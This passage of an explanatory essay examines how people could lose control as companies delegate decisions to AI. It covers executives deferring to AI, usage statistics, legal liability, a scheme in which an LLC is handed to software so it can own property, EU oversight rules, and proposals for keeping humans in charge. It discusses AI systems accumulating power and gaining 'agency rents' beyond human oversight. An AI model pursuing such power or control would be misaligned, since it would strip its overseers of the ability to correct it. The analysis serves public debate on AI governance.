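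The internet is a poor comparison for this change because a company that depends on the internet still chooses its own strategy, whereas Cotra's chief executives have handed theirs over to AI. They would keep their title and the legal power to overrule the AI, but would have good reason not to use that power. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 decisions right, and a chief executive overrules 20 of the 100, including four of the ten mistakes. This corrects four wrong decisions but reverses 16 right ones, leaving the company with 78 right decisions. Its board would soon look for a chief executive who overruled the AI less often.

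The people in Cotra's scenario have lost control of daily decisions. Shareholders still own the company and receive its profits, the board can dismiss the chief executive or change the AI, and governments can still set the rules. These powers give them real control if shareholders and officials can recognise when something has gone wrong and can act without losing too much. If they also rely on AI to tell them when something is wrong, and would lose money or fall behind a rival by ignoring it, their authority could become as nominal as the chief executive's.

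In a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan was much less relaxed about AI that owns companies or hires and fires people. Luna's shop already comes close to having AI hire and fire people. In the *Asterisk* conversation, Cotra proposes judging how suddenly AI might affect the world by whether AI companies are rapidly letting their own systems lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money. Narayanan agrees that this would be very strong evidence, and would change positions substantially in response.

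### How much people already delegate

Little of that evidence is public. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few AI companies hold most of the data on real-world use. It describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude's users, but Anthropic collected the data.

Anthropic's figures suggest that people are delegating more. Its September 2025 *Economic Index* report found that the share of Claude chats in which users handed over a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, 77% of use was automation, meaning Claude did the task with little back and forth.

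A later Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at programmers who use the company's coding agent. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching for problems, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

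These figures don't separate tasks, such as translating a contract, from decisions, such as whether to sign it, so they don't show how many firms let AI set prices or choose whom to hire. They also come from one company's customers, many of them programmers, who can usually test the results.

### Responsibility and ownership in law

Courts generally hold people and companies responsible for what their AI does. An Air Canada chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to compensate the passenger.

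Responsibility is harder to assign when several systems are involved. If a retailer's purchasing agent buys worthless stock from a supplier's sales agent, the fault might lie with either firm, the developer of the underlying model, or the company that turned the model into an agent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) examines such liability problems, including those that arise when agents work together. In Catalini, Hui and Wu's terms, each firm will check too little if it expects somebody else to pay.

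AI can't own property in its own name under current law, because it isn't a legal person. Some US states have ruled out changing this, including Utah, which passed a law in 2024 that bars its government bodies from recognising AI as a person. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires company directors to be human. These rules limit what an AI can keep for itself, so they would make it harder for AI systems to accumulate agency rents as Mazarin did.

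Companies complicate this, because they are legal persons and can own almost anything. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under some US laws, a person could set up a limited liability company, give software control of it through the operating agreement, and then withdraw. The company would own the property and the software would decide what to do with it. Even if courts rejected this arrangement, a human director could legally produce nearly the same result by approving everything the AI proposed.

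The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it automatically, override its decisions and stop it. Employers and other users must assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them to as late as December 2027.

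A law can easily require a stop button and a trained employee to press it, but it is much harder to require that the employee understand a system more capable than any expert. In an ordinary hiring case, the employee overseeing the AI can read a rejected application and form an opinion. But if the AI rejected someone because of a subtle pattern across millions of careers, the overseer might have no basis for disagreeing. The overseer would then formally satisfy the law but could only accept the decision or ignore the system altogether.

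### Keeping people in control by choice

Some AI developers argue that people should decide to stay in control rather than wait to see whether they do. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, calls the goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people, works with limited autonomy and concentrates on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy. Decoder's *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job* reports his forecast. Suleyman also opposes talking about AI as though it were conscious. This matters for control because people who believed that AI could suffer might want to give it legal rights, including the right to own property.

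Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, make a similar proposal for AI research. They want developers to train AI to work with human researchers at every stage, from choosing problems and designing experiments to analysing errors, instead of building AI that improves itself without people. They recommend new benchmarks that measure how well AI collaborates, since AI companies tend to improve whatever they measure. They think collaboration would be safer, because people could change direction along the way, and faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things.

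The claim about speed is plausible for now, but Weston and Foerster expect AI to eventually surpass people by a large margin on every measure. At that point, a laboratory that kept people involved might be slower than one that didn't. They want people to remain a necessary part of all decisions, but people would then be necessary only because a rule required it.

Governments could make such rules. In a November 2026 speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The hard part will be specifying what a country would have to do to comply with it.

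Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more specific proposals the same month. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let governments block dangerous training runs. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give people time to examine it first. Whether 90 days would be enough depends on how quickly people can find the problems, so checking is still the bottleneck.

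Competition is the main objection to all of these plans. A company that waits 90 days gives its rivals 90 days to catch up, and a company that keeps human managers may lose customers to a rival that replaces them. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but the AI Futures Project estimates this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A law could bind every company in a country, but governments have the same worry about foreign rivals. Some critics also suspect the motives of the companies that ask for rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which usually means an industry shapes regulation to suit itself.

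Competitors sometimes accept a common limit. Airlines still pay for two pilots in every large passenger jet, partly because the rule applies to their rivals too. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither gave up much by agreeing, since neither country wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Requiring people to make the important decisions in every company would cost money every day, and a country could gain by quietly letting its firms ignore the rule. Inspectors would also find this rule much harder to check than the two-pilot rule, because they would have to tell whether a manager had made a decision or had just signed what the AI recommended.
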